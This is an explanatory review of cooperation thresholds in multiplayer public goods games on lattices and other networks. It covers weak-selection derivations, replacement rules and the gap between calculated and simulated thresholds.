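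Under weak selection, as *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs* explains, clusters affect which type earns more, but earnings do not reshape the clusters. Players of the same type would end up side by side even if payoffs had no effect, since every copy lands next to its original. Weak selection therefore makes the problem manageable, because one can work out the clusters first, as if there were no game, and then determine which type does better in them.

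### From pairs to groups

The first result for networks between the two extremes came from Li, Wu and Wang (2013), in *Cooperation with both synergistic and local interactions can be worse than each*, which reached its journal in 2014. Each player has k neighbours and belongs to k + 1 groups of k + 1 players. Replacement is death-birth. With pair approximation, Li and colleagues found that selection favours cooperation in a large population if

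r > (k + 1)² / (k + 3)

As in the pair rule b/c > k, "favours" means a fixation probability above 1/N. The threshold is 25/7, or about 3.57, with four neighbours, and it is below the group size for any k. In simulations with 400 players and a million runs per estimate, the formula fit well on random networks where every player had the same number of neighbours. It fit less closely where the number varied around an average of ten.

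Thresholds have also been calculated for games in which each further contribution to a pool is worth δ times the one before. On a ring, where groups have three members, the first contribution has to be worth more than 18/(3δ² + 4δ + 3) times its cost. That is 1.99 for δ = 0.9, 1.8 for constant returns and 1.63 for δ = 1.1. With mildly increasing returns (δ = 1.05), the threshold first rose with the number of neighbours and then fell towards zero, so a moderate number was worst for cooperators. The fall is largely due to the size of the pool, because in a group of a hundred the last contribution is worth about 125 times the first.

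In *Evolutionary Games of Multiplayer Cooperation on Graphs*, Peña, Wu and colleagues (2016) extended the calculation to group games in general. They obtained an exact condition for rings and an approximate one for networks with three or more neighbours per player. Their simulations agreed with these conditions on rings and random networks but differed systematically on other networks.

Pair approximation cannot distinguish a triangular lattice from a random network with six neighbours per player, so it must be wrong on some networks. This does not matter in pair games under death-birth updating, where, as *Imitation dynamics on networks with incomplete information* notes, the threshold depends only on the population size and the number of neighbours. In group games a player's income also depends on its neighbours' neighbours, so it matters whether they are also the player's own neighbours.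 In 2019 Qi Su and colleagues derived exact thresholds for finite populations on regular networks, and these include the clustering coefficient.

### The square lattice, step by step

Wang and Szolnoki (2023), in *Inertia in spatial public goods games under weak selection*, give a derivation short enough to follow by hand. It uses a very large square lattice with groups of five, where each player's payoff is the average over its five groups. Using the average instead of the total divides every payoff by five, which does not change a weak-selection threshold.

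Start at a random cooperator and take steps to random neighbours, where a step may lead back to where the walk has just been. Let s₀ be the chance that the player at the start cooperates (which is 1), s₁ the chance that the player reached after one step does, s₂ the chance after two steps, and so on. The starting player's own group pays it (r/5)(s₀ + 4s₁). Each of its neighbours' four groups pays it (r/5)(s₁ + 4s₂). Averaged over the five groups, and after the cost, its expected payoff is

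π₀ = (r/25)(s₀ + 8s₁ + 16s₂) − s₀

The expected payoff of a player n steps away, πₙ, has the same form with every index raised by n.

The replacement rule determines which payoff the cooperator's must exceed. Under death-birth, the competitors for an empty site are two steps apart, so the condition is π₀ > π₂. Under pairwise comparison, the cooperator competes with its neighbour, so the condition is π₀ > π₁. Under imitation among all neighbours, a player may also keep its own strategy, so the cooperator competes with players one and two steps away. With four neighbours, the condition is π₀ > π₁/3 + 2π₂/3.

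The remaining step is to find how quickly s falls with distance. When payoffs have no effect, each player's strategy is a copy of a random neighbour's. Players n and n + 1 steps away are therefore equally likely to match the starting player, unless the n-step walk has returned to its start, where the match is certain. So in a very large population, the difference between sₙ and sₙ₊₁ is proportional to pₙ, the chance that a walk of n steps ends where it began.

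On the square lattice these chances are easy to find. A walk of no steps is always at its start, so p₀ = 1. One step always leaves, so p₁ = 0. The second step undoes the first in one case out of four, so p₂ = 1/4. Three steps can never close a loop on a square grid, so p₃ = 0. Measured in units of s₀ − s₁, the differences that matter for death-birth are

s₀ − s₂ = 1 + 0 = 1

s₁ − s₃ = 0 + 1/4 = 1/4

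s₂ − s₄ = 1/4 + 0 = 1/4

With these values, the condition π₀ > π₂ becomes

r/25 + 2r/25 + 4r/25 > 1

which means r > 25/7, or about 3.57, as in the formula from pair approximation. For pairwise comparison the differences are 1, 0 and 1/4. The middle term disappears, leaving r/25 + 4r/25 > 1, or r > 5. For imitation among all neighbours they are 1, 1/6 and 1/4, and the threshold is 75/19, or about 3.95.

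### What the terms stand for

The first and last terms do not depend on clustering. A cooperator gets back r/25 from its contribution to its own group and 4r/25 from its contributions to its neighbours' groups, which add up to the normalised factor, r/5. Under pairwise comparison, a cooperator has only these returns, so cooperators and defectors compete exactly as they would in a mixed population.

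The middle term, 2r/25, is the whole gain from clustering. Under death-birth updating, a cooperator has on average one more cooperating neighbour than its rival two steps away, and that neighbour contributes to two of the cooperator's five groups. Cooperators further out give no advantage on this lattice, because the rival has just as many.

The condition that Allen and colleagues derived for diffusing goods gives the same number. The producer keeps 5/25 of the good and each neighbour receives 2/25, and 1 divided by the sum of these shares is 25/7.

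On lattices with triangles, p₃ is no longer zero and a fourth term appears. Let t be the average number of neighbours that two adjacent players share. The death-birth threshold in a large population is then

r > G² / (G + 2 + t)

For the Moore neighbourhood t is 3, because players side by side share four neighbours and players diagonal to each other share two. This puts the threshold at 81/14, or about 5.79. The pair approximation's formula, which leaves out t, gives 7.36. Applied to several lattices, Wang and Szolnoki's formulas give these thresholds for large populations:

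| Lattice | Group size | Shared neighbours t | Pairwise comparison | Imitation among all neighbours | Death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honeycomb | 4 | 0 | 4 | 3.08 | 2.67 |
| Square, von Neumann | 5 | 0 | 5 | 3.95 | 3.57 |
| Kagomé | 5 | 1 | 5 | 3.57 | 3.13 |
| Triangular | 7 | 2 | 7 | 4.90 | 4.45 |
| Square, Moore | 9 | 3 | 9 | 6.23 | 5.79 |
| Square, 5 × 5 block | 25 | 12 | 25 | 16.48 | 16.03 |

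Triangles help cooperators under death-birth updating but have no effect under pairwise comparison. Group size affects the calculated thresholds much less than it affects those in simulations with stronger selection. As groups grow into large square blocks, the death-birth threshold levels off at r/G = 0.64, whereas Szolnoki and Perc's simulated threshold fell to 0.24 in groups of 301.

The threshold is lower when each player forms groups of n with n − 1 of its k neighbours, in every possible combination, and earns nothing from the groups that its neighbours form (Han, Chen and Szolnoki 2024, *When selection pays*). Under death-birth updating, cooperation then needs r above kn/(k + n − 1). With n = 2, this is equivalent to the pair rule b/c > k. With eight neighbours and groups of five, the threshold is 10/3, compared with the 7.36 that pair approximation gives for the usual game with eight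 neighbours.

Han and colleagues present this as an advantage of choosing only some neighbours, but part of it comes from ignoring the neighbours' groups. If a player on the square lattice includes all four neighbours, the formula gives 2.5, the death-birth threshold for focal payoffs, instead of 3.57. One extra cooperating neighbour adds r/5 to a cooperator's payoff in a single group of five, but only 2r/25 when payoffs are averaged over five groups. In simulations under pairwise comparison, however, cooperators survive at lower r with accumulated payoffs than with focal payoffs.

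### Small populations and reluctant players

The thresholds are higher in a finite population than in an infinite one. Wang and Szolnoki give (25N − 50)/(7N − 50) for death-birth updating on the square lattice with groups of five, which is 4.6 on a 5 × 5 grid and 3.62 on a 20 × 20 grid. For pairwise comparison the threshold is G(N − 1)/(N − G). Hauert and McAvoy give the same expression for random groups in a mixed population, so under weak selection the lattice does not change the pairwise comparison threshold at any population size.

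Their main subject was inertia, a reluctance to switch strategy. A player deciding whether to imitate multiplies its own fitness by a factor q, and with groups of five the threshold in a large population is

r > (50 + 25q) / (14 + 5q)

At q = 0 the player's own strategy carries no weight, and the formula gives the death-birth threshold of 3.57. The threshold rises to 3.95 at q = 1, which is ordinary imitation, and approaches 5 as q grows without limit. Inertia therefore replaces competition between players two steps apart with competition between neighbours, which removes the gain from clustering. It has no effect under pairwise comparison, where neighbours already compete.

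Wang and Szolnoki checked the formula in simulations that began with half the players cooperating. Selection favours cooperation in these simulations if the average final share of cooperators is above one half. On the small grids they averaged 10,000 to two million runs for each point, and the share crossed one half at the value the formula predicted. Snapshots at r = 4 also showed that reluctant players formed clusters more slowly, which left defectors more borders to exploit.

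### Why 3.57 and 3.74 are answers to different questions

The simulated survival threshold of 3.74 does not confirm the calculated death-birth threshold of 3.57, although the two are close. The simulations used pairwise comparison, for which the calculated threshold is 5. They also ran at K = 0.5, which is about a thousandth of the noise in Wang and Szolnoki's checks on small grids when both are expressed for accumulated payoffs.

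The two numbers also measure different things. Above 3.74, cooperators persist alongside defectors for as long as anyone has simulated a large grid, whereas above 3.57, a lone cooperator is more likely to take over than a player whose payoff has no effect. The 3.57 calculation leaves out coexistence because one type soon takes over under weak selection.

The review by Wang and colleagues illustrates the difference with two runs of a prisoner's dilemma on a 100 × 100 lattice, using death-birth updating and a temptation of 1.7. At a selection strength of 0.01, the pattern resembled random drift and one type soon took over. At 0.1, both types persisted in a shifting pattern. The theory accurately predicts the first kind of outcome but has no formula for the second.

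As noise rises, the simulated survival and takeover thresholds for pairwise comparison converge, as expected, on the calculated value of r = 5. At lower noise, cooperators survive below r = 5 because payoffs then determine which clusters grow, an effect the calculation excludes by assuming weak selection.

According to *Evolutionary dynamics of any multiplayer game on regular graphs*, no simple general solution exists for stronger selection unless P = NP (every problem whose solutions are easy to check is also easy to solve). The paper instead extends the weak-selection equations to any number of strategies. Under pairwise comparison, the lattice has no effect on cooperators and defectors alone, so any effect it has once punishers are added must come from the punishers. The calculation gives a punishment strength above which defectors either die out or join a rock-paper-scissors cycle, which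 agrees qualitatively with the simulated phase diagrams.

### Equations for any noise level, without loops

Takiguchi and Nemoto made the opposite compromise, using approximate master equations that apply at any noise level but treat the network as a tree, with no loops. They used the focal game with four neighbours, in which a player's payoff depends only on its own type and on the number m of its neighbours that cooperate. This sorts the population into ten classes, cooperators and defectors with m from 0 to 4. The equations track how the share of each class changes as players and their neighbours switch type. Pair approximation tracks less detail, keeping only the average number of cooperating neighbours for each type.

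Without noise, only the sign of a payoff difference matters. A cooperator with m cooperating neighbours earns more than a defector with m′ if r(m + 1 − m′)/5 > 1. Since m and m′ are whole numbers, the comparison can change only when r passes 5, 5/2, 5/3 or 5/4. The equations give a survival threshold of r = 2.5, and defectors never vanish, however large r is. At high noise the threshold is 5, as in the random-walk calculation.

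Takiguchi and Nemoto also derive a lower bound on r that holds at every noise level. The best-placed cooperator at a border has three cooperating neighbours and the worst-placed defector has one, so the cooperator's lead is 3r/5 − 1. If r is below 5/3, this lead is negative, so every encounter between the two types favours the defector and cooperators cannot survive. The bound equals the focal threshold for a straight border on the square lattice.

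The equations matched simulations on random networks of 100,000 players at both low and high noise. But at low noise and r around 4, the simulated boundary between survival and extinction was sharper than the calculated one. Takiguchi and Nemoto attribute the difference to the limited size of the simulated network and to the approximation itself.

Ignoring loops causes a large error on the square lattice. At almost zero noise, cooperators there die out at any r below 5 in the focal game, so the equations put the threshold at half its true value. The equations are more accurate on the kagomé lattice, where cooperators and defectors coexist for r between 2.5 and 5. The paper's explanation is that the approximation gets worse as the clustering coefficient rises, because neighbours who share a neighbour have similar surroundings, but this does not fit the result well. The square lattice has no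 triangles, so its loops of four sites probably cause the error.

These loops do not affect the weak-selection thresholds, which depend on walks of at most three steps. A square lattice and a random network with four neighbours per player therefore have the same death-birth threshold of 25/7.

### Networks where players differ

Every site on a lattice looks the same, so a single set of return probabilities describes them all. *Public goods games on any population structure* (Wang and Su, 2024; revised journal version 2026) removed the restriction to identical sites for weak selection. The method traces strategies backwards in time. Each player copied its strategy from a neighbour, who copied it from another, and so on. The lines traced back from two players eventually meet at a common source, and players whose lines met recently are likely to have the same strategy.

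Let τᵢⱼ be the expected time back to the meeting point for players i and j. It is 0 if i and j are the same player, and otherwise

τᵢⱼ = 1 + ½ (average of τ between j and the neighbours of i) + ½ (average of τ between i and the neighbours of j)

This gives one linear equation for every pair of players. The threshold for r is a ratio of two sums over the solutions. Under pairwise comparison the sums run over players one step apart, and under death-birth updating they run over players two steps apart. On regular networks the ratio reduces to the earlier formulas.

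The method is exact in the limit of weak selection, but it does not scale well to large populations. Wang and colleagues report that a laptop runs out of memory at about a thousand players and that the largest published calculation covered about 5,000. The same laptop can simulate a 400 × 400 lattice, which has 160,000 players.

The simplest case is a star, in which one hub is linked to n leaves that have no other neighbours. Under death-birth, an emptied leaf always takes the hub's strategy, and all the leaves compete for an emptied hub, so selection depends only on payoff differences between leaves. Each leaf belongs to the hub's group, which gives every leaf the same return, and to a group of two with the hub. A cooperating leaf contributes 2 units, one to each group, and gets back r/2 more than a defecting leaf. Selection therefore favours cooperators if r is above 4, however many leaves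 there are. On very large stars the threshold is also 4 under the other replacement rules. In the pair game, selection cannot favour cooperation on a star.

In calculations for random networks of 100 players, more neighbours per player raised the threshold. Triangles of linked players lowered it noticeably only under death-birth updating, as on lattices. As links became concentrated on a few players, cooperators gained slightly at first, but stronger inequality hurt them.

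### Is it still a dilemma?

Although a star's hub group may have thousands of members, most groups on a star are pairs. In a pair, a contribution multiplied by the threshold of 4 returns twice its value to the contributor. Wang and Su acknowledge the objection that once r exceeds the group size, contributors get back more than they put in, so there may be no social dilemma left to overcome.

When players imitate one another, self-interest alone does not determine whether they cooperate. In a fully connected network, where the whole population forms one group, cooperators lose even if the multiplication factor r exceeds the group size N and everyone would gain by contributing. Contributors can earn more than non-contributors, and so attract imitators, only when the network splits the population into different groups.

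The reply is correct about imitation, but it answers a different question from the one that makes clustering interesting, which is whether the network can sustain contributions that cost more than they return. The payoffs allow a test. Contributing pays for itself when r exceeds the number of a player's groups divided by the sum of 1/size over those groups. For very large networks this can be set beside Wang and Su's thresholds:

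| Network | Contributing pays for itself above r = | Selection favours it above r =, pairwise comparison | Selection favours it above r =, death-birth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square lattice, four neighbours | 5 | 5 | 3.57 |
| Square lattice, eight neighbours | 9 | 9 | 5.79 |
| One star | 2 for the hub, 4 for a leaf | 4 | 4 |
| Two stars joined at their hubs | 2 for a hub, 4 for a leaf | 2.67 | 1.82 |
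| Many stars, all hubs joined | 2 for a hub, 4 for a leaf | 2 | 1.33 |
| "Ceiling fan": a hub in many triangles | 3 for the hub, 4.5 for a leaf | 5.25 | 3.38 |

On a single star, selection favours cooperation only once every player gains by contributing, when there is no longer a dilemma to overcome. The same is true of both square lattices under pairwise comparison. On the ceiling fan, pairwise comparison produces less cooperation than self-interest would, because between 4.5 and 5.25 selection favours defectors even though every player would gain by contributing.

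Under death-birth updating, selection can favour contributing on the lattices and the joined stars even when no player gains by it. On two joined stars, this happens when r is between 1.82 and 2, probably because each hub competes with another, unlike the hub of a lone star. A hub whose leaves have copied it earns close to r − 1 per group if it cooperates and close to 0 if it defects.

The same test weakens Wang and Su's broader claim that group games support cooperation on almost all networks. They calculated thresholds for all 12,111 connected networks of three to eight players, and 98.6–99.1% had a threshold of at most 30, depending on the replacement rule. Only the fully connected networks had no threshold. In the pair game, no network allowed cooperation under pairwise comparison or birth-death, and about half did under death-birth. But no group in these networks has more than eight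 members, so once r is above 8, contributors always get back more than they put in from their own contribution. Many of the thresholds counted as favourable may lie in that range. In the pair game, a cooperator never gets back any of its own gift, which partly explains the difference between the two games' results.

Wang and Su also applied the method to four recorded networks: alliances among 16 tribes in New Guinea, working preferences among 29 Australian seventh-graders, a food web in the Everglades and body contacts among 17 barn swallows. The thresholds were between 1.37 and 2.33 times the average number of neighbours. For the tribes, who had 7.25 allies on average, the threshold for r is between about 13 and 17, while the average group has 8.25 members. The threshold would be lower on a regular network of the same density, even under pairwise comparison. Wang and Su conclude that the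 network alone cannot fully explain cooperation in such populations, and suggest memory, social norms and concern about punishment or reward as other likely causes.
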